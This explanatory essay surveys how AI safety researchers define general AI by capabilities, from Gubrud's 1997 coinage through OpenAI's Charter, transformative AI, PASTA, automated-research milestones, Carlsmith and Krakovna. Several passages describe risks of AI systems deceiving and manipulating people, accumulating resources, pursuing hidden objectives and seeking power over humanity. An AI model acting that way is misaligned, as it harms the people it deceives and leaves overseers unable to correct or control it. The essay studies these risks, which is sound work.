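# How AI safety researchers define general AI by its capabilities

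## What do "general AI" and "capability" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence that is competent across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform. But most people who study the dangers of advanced AI define AGI by what a system can do, and leave open whether it thinks as people do, understands anything, or has experiences of its own.

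The opposite of general AI is narrow AI. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, use that term for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or theorem proving. A chess engine beats any human player, but it cannot draft a letter, and it cannot play draughts unless someone writes a new program for that. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can draft the letter, translate it, write a short computer program and discuss a chess opening, even if it plays the opening badly.

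A language model is general because of the range of things it can do after training, even though developers train it on the single task of predicting the next word in a passage of text. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, explains that predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this task can handle an open-ended set of requests.

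### Capability, performance and generality

A capability is something a system can do when someone sets it to the task, by whatever method. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that demonstrating that a system can perform a task is enough to show it has the capability, even if legal, ethical or social obstacles keep the system out of use. This matters for risk because an unreleased model already has its capabilities, and a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Researchers call capabilities general when they serve many different tasks, as planning, learning and modelling the world do.

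Performance is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people, and the result depends heavily on which people. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against people who are literate and fluent in English. A model that writes a passable business letter might rank above the median of that group but well below the median professional writer.

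Generality is the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. A system can perform very well with little generality, or poorly with a lot of it. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it does arithmetic far better than any person and does nothing else. The first large language models were general but, in Musser's words, "barely articulate". In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals could match skilled adults at short essays and simple coding, but were closer to an unskilled person on most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. A system with such a mix of strong and weak abilities has an uneven or, more commonly, "jagged" profile.

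Performance and generality are separate, but how general a system is depends on the standard of performance used. A chatbot from 2023 is broad by the standard of an unskilled adult but close to narrow by the standard of an expert. Some disputes about AGI come from using different standards, and they can persist even when both sides agree on the facts about a system. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough when a system can attempt mathematics or code but is not reliably correct.

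### Human-level and human-like

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which thinks as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which thinks in the way people do. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but neither implies the other. A chess engine plays far above human level by searching through millions of positions, which no human player could do. Researchers have also spent decades building "cognitive architectures" such as Soar and ACT-R, programs whose organisation follows theories of human memory and problem solving. Such a program can resemble a person in how it works and still be much worse than a person at most tasks.

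Definitions of general AI divide along the same line. A capability definition refers only to what the system can do, while a process definition refers to how it works inside. Morris and colleagues count consciousness and sentience (the ability to have feelings) as processes, along with thinking or understanding in a human way, and recommend leaving all of these out of the definition of AGI. But a process definition does not have to involve consciousness. Subasioglu and Subasioglu propose one based on architecture, for instance on whether a system combines its different senses in one shared representation, and they designed it not to depend on whether the system has experiences.

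Some researchers object to capability definitions mainly because these give engineers no guidance about what to build. That is a fair objection from someone planning a research programme. But someone worried about catastrophe needs to work out what a system could bring about, whoever built it and however it works, and a description of its abilities is more useful for that than a description of its design. This preference may not be permanent. Morris and colleagues allow that measures of process could become relevant to future definitions as methods for examining the inside of AI models improve.

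AI capabilities can also exceed human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (Thorne, 2026) recounts that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". That term is unrelated to superintelligence as defined here.

### Where the term came from

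The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed craft of building things atom by atom. Gubrud (1997) argued that factories able to copy themselves would destabilise any confrontation between rough equals, because each side could multiply its arsenal within days, would fear falling behind, and would feel pressure to start first. Gubrud also argued that advanced AI might create the same danger, even if the nanotechnology never worked.

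Gubrud's definition has three parts. The systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Morris and colleagues read this as a mixture of process and capability, because of the comparison with the brain's complexity, and they object that today's models succeed without learning as humans do. The wording supports that reading, but Gubrud loosens the comparison in the lines that follow. The systems need not copy the brain, be "conscious", or have any ability that their job does not require. They must be able to replace human brains in tasks that range from running a mine to planning a battle. Taken with those lines, the passage is very nearly a capability definition, and only its opening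 clause is about hardware.

Gubrud focused on machines that could replace people because he feared their effect on arms production and war. He argued that people limit both more than materials or machines do, because people get tired, make mistakes, and resist being sent into senseless wars. A machine that could do their work would lift those limits, and a government could order a fully automated military into action "without delay or resistance". Such machines would also be easy to multiply, since a copy of a program does not need twenty years of schooling. Gubrud's reasoning applies whether or not the machine has a mind, and it led him to conclude that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability.

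Gubrud's article seems to have played no part in the term's later spread. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes how the phrase came up again in about 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin, also an AI researcher, were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel knew their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. Other accounts differ slightly. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, date the term's popularisation to 2001, and the AI developer Peter Voss said in an interview with Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg decided on the term together.

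The group wanted a name because the rest of the field had moved away from their goal. Most AI research at the time produced specialised programs, and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the popularity of "AGI" to computer scientists frustrated by this narrowing. Goertzel had two objections to the existing term "strong AI". He thought it misleadingly implied that existing systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, were weak, and philosophers already used it for an idea they associated with John Searle, that a computer which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" avoided that question. The name was inspired by "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, which IQ tests aim to measure in people, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction by the AGI researcher Pei Wang. Goertzel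 liked the echo of the psychological term but had doubts about the words "general" and "intelligence", since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

A community slowly formed around the name "AGI". In Muehlhauser's 2013 interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel describes a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which revealed that many AI researchers hoped to build general AI but kept quiet about it for fear of harming their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel wanted them to be neutral about method because, he said, earlier discussions of human-level AI tended to tie the goal to one particular approach. This neutrality favours capability definitions, because people who disagree about how to build a machine can still agree on what it should be able to do. The separation between goal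 and method was never complete. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence*, some writers used "AGI" more specifically for a style of design, associated above all with Goertzel, that combines modules of different types.

### Who needed a definition, and why

Goertzel's circle wanted to build AGI, while safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and how to prevent it. Some work at AI laboratories and some at independent institutes, and much of their discussion takes place on online forums such as LessWrong. The two groups overlap: Legg, who suggested the name AGI, also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper that discusses AGI as a marker of extreme risk.

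The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an institute of this kind, conducted the 2013 interview. MIRI was trying to found a field it called "Friendly AI research", and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, asked Goertzel how to do this. Muehlhauser had described the task as making sure that the first self-improving intelligent machines would be friendly to humans and stay that way. Goertzel thought this wording was too narrow because it assumed the danger would come from self-improving machines and would put off researchers who saw the risk differently. He suggested a broader aim of raising the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values as AI advances beyond the human level. This aim doesn't require a theory of how the machines will work, but it does require some idea of what "the human level" is.

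Safety researchers first needed a definition of general AI to state what they feared. According to the LessWrong Wiki entry, an AGI able to operate across many domains could become better than any human in any of them, and its values could be alien to ours. If those values were hostile to human interests, the AGI would pose a large existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. This argument depends on wide competence and wrong goals, not on consciousness.

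A forecast of general AI is also of no use to readers who don't know how the term is defined. Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent, according to The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. For Legg, "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would come three to six years after that.

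Morris and colleagues note that some people use AGI to mark the point at which extreme risks begin, when systems might be able to deceive and manipulate people, accumulate resources, outwit humans in many domains or improve themselves. Such a marker works only if people can tell when they have reached it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser points out that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Someone deciding whether to tighten security at a laboratory would need to know which meaning OpenAI intended.

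## Which definitions do safety researchers use?

Under OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, AGI means systems that are "highly autonomous" and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived. Some safety researchers use the Charter's definition or a similar one. Others define AGI by whether it can automate research, how much it changes society, whether it surpasses people in nearly every domain, or whether it has a few properties that would make it dangerous. A system can meet some of these definitions and not others.

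### Economic work

OpenAI needed a definition because it made promises about AGI in its Charter. It promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft later gave the term legal weight.

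"Highly autonomous" rules out a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer who has to check every clause, however good the drafts are. But the phrase doesn't specify how much independence a system needs, so one that works alone for a week and then asks its manager three questions might or might not count.

"Outperform" means doing better than people, not just as well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, paraphrase the definition as work "at or above human level", which is a slightly lower bar. The Charter also does not specify which humans a system must outperform. Most people cannot read an X-ray, so a program could outperform "humans" at radiology and still be worse than every radiologist. The definition also leaves out cost, though no hospital would replace its radiologists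 with a slightly better system that cost a hundred times their pay.

"Most" is hard to apply because work can be measured in several ways. Suppose an economy has 60 drivers, builders and carers who each earn $20,000 a year, and 40 office workers who each earn $50,000. An AI that outperforms people at all the office jobs covers 40 percent of the jobs but 62.5 percent of the wages, so it is AGI if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by jobs. Sarma and colleagues make the more general complaint that the definition leaves unclear which tasks qualify and how many of them "most" is.

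"Economically valuable work" includes physical work, since the Charter does not limit the phrase to desk jobs. An AI without capable robots therefore could not count farming, nursing or plumbing toward a majority of that work. The work people are paid to do also changes over time. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. If "work" means whatever people are paid for at the time, AI could keep advancing for decades without covering most of it.

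This economic approach is older than the term AGI. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 about machines that could substitute for any human function in an organisation, and he discussed them in purely economic terms. The approach is attractive because jobs and wages are public facts, so researchers can use employers' decisions instead of designing a test of intelligence. But the share of the economy is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because very few people earn a living by designing pathogens or breaking into power grids. A system could become extremely good at both without moving any closer to AGI in the Charter's sense.

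In a later statement about planning for AGI, OpenAI also defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. A system that only answered questions, and answered them better than any person, would meet this definition but not the Charter's. OpenAI could therefore be using either definition when it announces that AGI is near.

### Effect on the world

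*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Holden Karnofsky wanted the term to cover AI with enormous effects, whether or not it resembled a person. He helped lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, which was enough to justify spending money on the issue.

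Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than AGI, superintelligence or "high-level machine intelligence", a phrase from expert surveys for AI that can do the work of most professions as well as a typical person. A transformative system might lack many human abilities. For instance, it might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, but be of little use for anything else. He also considered AI that led to a dramatic leap in surveillance, but thought whether it counted as transformative would depend on how events unfolded.

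The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on a website for safety research, contrasts the term with AGI and superintelligence on the ground that those two refer to capabilities and transformative AI refers to effects. That is true only of Karnofsky's short definition. He thought it left too much to judgement and added a longer one, under which AI is transformative if it meets any of three descriptions:

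- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as autonomous weapons might be.

The description about jobs resembles the Charter's definition but is more exact. Karnofsky includes cost, names two ways of counting, and fixes the list of tasks at 2016 so that the target doesn't change when people move into new work. The description about scientists combines a capability with credit that historians would award later.

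Readers often underestimate how large a change Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy later explained that people confused transformative AI with the "4th industrial revolution", a term that usually refers to something much smaller. It compared events across recorded history on six measures of human empowerment and well-being, and found that the original industrial revolution far outweighed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found similar confusion among researchers, some of whom used the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others meant something more drastic.

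Even when the size of a transition is settled, its cause is hard to identify. The world economy grew far more between 1940 and 2020, as computers spread, than between 1760 and 1840. Ordinary software has arguably already helped cause a change of the required size, though cheap energy, trade and public health also contributed. Karnofsky's longer definition addresses part of this objection, because no program in 2016 could do a scientist's whole job.

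Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to act on the definition. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often run together: a system with some capability first exists, organisations use it, and society changes as a result. Karnofsky's short definition refers to the third. Open Philanthropy softens this by pointing out that an effect can be more or less locked in before it is visible, as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been by 1810, though somebody living then would have had trouble knowing that. The definition works well for a foundation deciding whether AI deserves attention at all, but a laboratory deciding when to secure its model needs an earlier sign.

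### Automating research

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described a capability that he thought could produce such a transition by itself. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and used the name for any AI able to "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. He was partly trying to avoid the "unnecessary baggage" of the debate about AGI. He thought this century could be the most important in history without AGI, because something narrower would be enough.

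Karnofsky chose research as the defining capability because automating it would create a feedback loop. The pace of new technology depends on how many minds are working on it, and the human population grows slowly. Computers already speed up parts of research, but the parts people still have to do limit the pace. AI that could do every part, including making more AI, would remove that limit. Better ideas would lead to more AI systems doing research, which would produce more ideas. The systems would not need to be cleverer than people, since a company could copy them and run the copies at different speeds.

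This argument depends on the word "all". Suppose a project takes 100 days and its steps have to follow one another. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly but people still need 10 days for the rest, the project can go at most ten times faster. That limit disappears only when AI takes over the remaining human steps.

The definition does not specify how large the speed-up has to be. Automation of the last steps might also come gradually. A scientist from 1900 would probably say that machines have already taken over most of the calculating, drawing and searching that research used to involve, yet growth has stayed within familiar bounds. Even with full automation, cells would take time to grow and factories would take time to build. Karnofsky believes that full automation would bring explosive progress, but he argues for this separately from the definition. That seems right, because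 people can check whether a laboratory still needs its human researchers without first agreeing on how fast science would go without them, though anyone forecasting the consequences has to state the speed-up they assume.

PASTA can be one system or a collection of them, and no single AI in a collection would have to be general. Karnofsky expected a collection in which some AIs write papers, some criticise designs, some judge whether an idea is original, and "manager" AIs assign the work.

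In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to be a growing range of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or checking a circuit design. He thought people were wrong to imagine it as a single agent that learns every job. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could cover any task people wanted done, including tasks nobody had thought of yet, so the collection as a whole would be general.

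Drexler saw this as a reason to doubt that very capable AI must be an agent with its own goals. Karnofsky was less reassured, warning that the systems making up PASTA might acquire objectives their designers did not know about, because training rewards results and reveals little about how a system gets them. On either view, an inspector who tests each model separately could find only narrow tools and miss that the models can run a research institute when connected.

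### Stages of automating AI research

Much of the recent discussion concerns AI research alone, because that is where the feedback loop would start. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Claude's maker, Anthropic, considers AI research that involves no humans. He means a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and he puts the chance of it by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. His definition does not specify how much better the successor has to be. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but they did not specify how much of the research AI would have to do.

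The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has specified this in the most detail. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the group has largely abandoned the term AGI, except as a loose label for a set of milestones. The group has since reworded several of these milestones, and the table gives the latest version of each.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test |
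|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All the programming at a leading AI company | The company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI research and development | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers in the world working without AI |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI research far beyond any human's | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
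| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than the best humans | In those same jobs, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

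The first two milestones are defined by what a company would choose if it had to give up either its people or its AI. This avoids the need to measure intelligence, and a company that depends on its researchers has good reason to know what they are worth. But no company will actually face that choice, and outsiders would have to trust its answer. The 2025 version also limits computing power. An Automated Coder, for example, may use only 5 percent of the company's supply, so a system that needed far more to do the work would not count.

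For the two superintelligent milestones, the group measures leads in standard deviations, a statistical measure of spread. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a Superintelligent AI Researcher has to be 9 above it. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good. This definition makes "far better" precise, but it extrapolates far beyond any human who could be tested.

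Sarma and colleagues trace TED-AI to 2024 forecasting work by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher. TED-AI is the milestone closest to the usual idea of AGI, and the AI Futures Project uses it to define "AGI" in charts of how its forecasts have changed. Unlike the Charter's definition, it leaves out physical work. It also covers only what the AI could do, so an AI could meet it without anyone losing a job. The AI does not have to be able to do all the jobs at once.

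These distinctions let the group forecast each milestone separately. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They care most about the Superhuman AI Researcher because from that point AI could improve itself without human researchers, and they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. In some simulations from the group's model, superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power is available.

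### Performance in virtually all domains

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a much more demanding definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what would happen if machines surpassed people and whether people could keep control. As Karnofsky quotes it, a superintelligence is "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom left open how the machine works and whether it is conscious. He also did not quantify "greatly" or list the domains, whereas Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a mathematical formula for intelligence.

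The vagueness did little harm to Bostrom's purpose, because he was asking what could happen if machines were far ahead of people, and that question does not depend on exactly where "far ahead" begins. The vagueness matters more when the term appears in a proposed ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

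The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition, but makes explicit that the system has to outperform the best people as well as typical ones. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defined the word more loosely, as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans".

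Some supporters include the danger in the definition itself. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute's press release for the statement, the actor Stephen Fry argues that superintelligence would by definition be a power "we could neither understand nor control". Under that definition, the ban could never end, because nobody can show that an uncontrollable thing is controllable. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it describes only how capable the system is, so evidence might still settle whether people could control it.

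### Lists of properties

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines the argument that AI systems might seek power over people and end up disempowering humanity. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, lists three properties a system would need for the argument to apply. A system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It is capable of "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It has "strategic awareness" if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

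Carlsmith's definition does not require breadth. A system that was good at persuasion but bad at mathematics could meet it, while a system that predicted the shapes of proteins very well would not, because it makes no plans. This fits his purpose better than a measure of general ability would, since a machine has to understand how power is useful before it can pursue power as a means to something else. But planning and strategic awareness are harder to observe than success at a task. Both refer to a model of the world inside the system, which makes his definition close to a process definition, although a tester can still look for them in behaviour.

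Carlsmith's list also leaves out some dangers. For example, a system with no plans of its own could help a terrorist make a weapon. Carlsmith was not trying to cover misuse, so this omission is not a flaw in his argument, but it would be a serious gap in a general safety rule.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is mostly about the good that AI could do in areas such as medicine and economic development. Amodei found the term "AGI" imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction, so he listed the capabilities of "powerful AI" instead. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It could use everything a person working remotely can use, from a keyboard to video calls. It could spend days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when needed,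 as a good employee would. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

Amodei's list also includes quantity and speed, which most other definitions ignore. The computers that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, on separate tasks or together. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One AI as good as a leading virologist would be useful or worrying, but a million of them could change what a government or a criminal group is able to attempt. The number and speed of the copies depend on the hardware, so the same model could count as "powerful AI" in a large data centre but not in a small one.

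### A system that excels only at research

An AI could surpass the best human researchers at every step of science and engineering, including AI research. It could read the literature, plan experiments, run them in automated laboratories and develop new technology from the results. But the same AI could be worse than most office workers at payroll, scheduling, sales and handling customer complaints, and very bad at conversation.

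| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No | Research is a small part of paid work |
| Transformative AI, short definition | Not yet | Society has to change first |
| Transformative AI, longer definition | Possibly | It can do all that scientists do, but one of its inventions has to drive a transition |
| PASTA | Yes | It automates all the human work in research |
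| Clark's automated AI research | Yes | It could build its own successor |
| Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher | Yes, if it is cheap enough to run | It replaces both programmers and AI researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Unclear | This depends on how far it surpasses the best human |
| TED-AI and artificial superintelligence | No | It fails at many cognitive tasks |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | It is strong in too few domains |
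| Carlsmith's list | Unclear | It has advanced capability and makes plans, but may not understand what power would bring |
| Amodei's powerful AI | In part | It has the scientific ability but could not work as an all-round remote employee |

A labour ministry could reasonably go by the Charter and conclude that most jobs are safe for now, but a laboratory would be wrong to reason the same way about its security. The system is weak at office work, but that is a technical problem, and the system is best at solving technical problems. Its owner could have it design an AI that handles payroll and complaints, and the answer in several rows of the table might change within months.

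The proposed ban on superintelligence is harder to apply. The research system is not a superintelligence, so a company could build it without breaking the ban. But the signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and a company that used this system to work on a more general successor would be developing one. An inspector could not detect this by testing the system's capabilities, and would have to find out what the company was using it for.

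## Why do they speak of capabilities instead of intelligence?

Some safety researchers avoid the word "intelligence" when they explain the danger of AI, even though it is part of the name AGI. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for this in a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum. *Intelligence*, a chapter of an online textbook by the French research centre CeSIA, quotes her advice to "talk about capabilities, not intelligence" when discussing AI risks. Krakovna had seen public discussions of catastrophe go wrong because people meant different things by "intelligence", thought it involved consciousness, or dismissed the danger on the grounds that nobody could define the word.

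### Krakovna's argument

Krakovna starts from safety researchers' fear of losing control of highly capable systems. She gives two definitions of general AI that people working on these risks commonly use. One is PASTA, AI that automates all the human work in research. The other, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, refers to an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Neither mentions consciousness or likeness to people. Krakovna expects that a system meeting these definitions could plan far ahead, model the world, do scientific research, and manipulate and deceive people.

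She finds five problems with the word "intelligence". The first is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. People associate intelligence with being human, alive, conscious or emotional, so they may wrongly conclude that a machine without feelings cannot be a threat. A program that shuts down a power grid causes the same blackout whether or not it has experiences.

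The word "intelligence" also makes it easy to dismiss progress. When a system does something impressive, critics often reply that it lacks true intelligence or real understanding. Krakovna's example is the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which implies that they string likely words together without grasping the meaning. The critics may be right, but if the system can do something dangerous, the risk is the same. Critics can also respond to a new capability by asking for a harder task, but once they name one, such as finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program, a test can show whether the system can do it.

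Krakovna is probably right that people more readily call someone intelligent for being good at mathematics than for being good at politics. This is another problem with the word, because an AI trying to overpower humanity might have more use for political skills such as persuasion and manipulation. Scientific ability could also be dangerous, though, and Karnofsky is concerned about PASTA because such a system could be very good at science.

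Krakovna also complains that "intelligence" is too abstract. It can become a mythical ideal that no real system could meet, whereas "competence" prompts people to specify how competent they mean. Finally, she says the word is associated with harmful ideologies. She does not name any, but an obvious example is the use of intelligence tests to rank races and justify eugenics. This association doesn't make an argument about AI risk less sound, but it could make some people less willing to listen.

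Krakovna then restates the basic case for catastrophic risk without the word "intelligence". She argues that the world is on course to build generally capable AI within a few decades, and that such AI would probably outcompete or overpower people. To support the first claim, she points to the growing range of tasks that OpenAI's models could do from GPT-2 to GPT-4. She also cites scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers add computing power, data and size. People can check this trend without deciding whether the models have become more intelligent.

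For the second step, she compares humans with other species. Some animals may be more intelligent than people in certain ways, but language and technology let people reshape the environment and drive other species to extinction. The comparison is loose, because no other species designed humans or had a chance to test them first. Speaking of capabilities makes it easier to see that the argument still lacks an account of how an AI would go from being able to do many things to being in control.

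Krakovna's advice applies only to discussions of catastrophic risk. People who build AI often want to capture some aspect of intelligence or give a system real understanding, and she thinks it is useful to investigate whether they have succeeded. She wants to keep that question out of discussions of risk because a system could cause a catastrophe without real understanding.

### Optimization power and competence

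Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had looked for a more exact idea 15 years earlier. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how well a mind steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. The calculation ranks every possible outcome by the mind's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved. The fewer there are, the less likely it is that chance would have done as well. Yudkowsky expressed the result in bits:

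optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a delivery company could arrange its day in 1,024 ways, and its software finds the fourth-best. A random choice would do at least as well one time in 256, so the software has shown 8 bits of optimization power. A result that a random choice would equal or beat one time in a million scores about 20 bits.

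The calculation works the same way whether or not the mind is conscious, but it requires knowing what the mind wants. If 30 coin tosses give a random-looking sequence, somebody might have wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposed inferring the preferences from some of the evidence, and assuming a mind is at work only if this predicts events better than a simpler explanation. He accepted that nobody could calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal to compare cruder methods against.

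Yudkowsky's measure also helps explain why people keep changing the standard for machine intelligence. They judge a machine against solutions that seem obvious to them, so a program that does worse looks stupid even if its result would almost never occur by chance.

Readers objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a process needs, and that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits measured in any one field. He kept the word "intelligence" but redefined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires success in many fields.

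Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine's competence makes it dangerous, whether or not it is conscious. But he also kept using the word "intelligent", and *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account of a podcast debate, describes the confusion that followed.

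The computer scientists Russell and Mitchell debated whether trying to build "true AI" is a major threat to humanity's survival. Mitchell argued that it is not, because a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction. In her view, a machine that used all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even people have, so it should not be credited with superhuman intelligence. Russell, who considered trying to build true AI a major threat, replied that powerful systems could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that nobody knows how to write down everything people mean by "good" as a single objective.

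A listener to the debate between Russell and Mitchell thought they were using "intelligence" to mean two different things. Russell meant the ability to influence the future in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly and helpful. If they had debated "capable" machines instead, Mitchell would have found it hard to deny that a machine able to burn up the universe was capable. They would still have disagreed about whether a machine that can work out what people mean will also act on it. One reader of the listener's account thought it might not, just as people can learn that their parents wanted them to have different desires and still keep their own.

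### Later use of the idea

Other writers soon used similar language, though it is unclear whether Krakovna influenced them. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a paper by AI researchers, warned that general systems may "outperform human abilities across many critical domains" within this decade or the next. In the same month, Wood (2023), in *Better concepts for a better debate about the future of AI*, suggested replacing "AGI" and "artificial superintelligence" with new terms such as "Potentially Catastrophic AI". Unlike "capable AI", that name assumes that the system could cause a catastrophe, which is what an argument about risk has to establish.

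The AI Safety Atlas, the textbook that quotes Krakovna, is the clearest case of influence. CeSIA considers defining intelligence by imitation of human conversation, consciousness, resemblance to the brain, or how efficiently a system learns. It then chooses capabilities for most of the book, because a system that can plan, manipulate or deceive is a risk even if it does so by sophisticated pattern matching. The textbook perhaps dismisses learning too soon. A system that learns new skills quickly might pass today's safety tests and be dangerous next month, and testers can measure how fast it learns.

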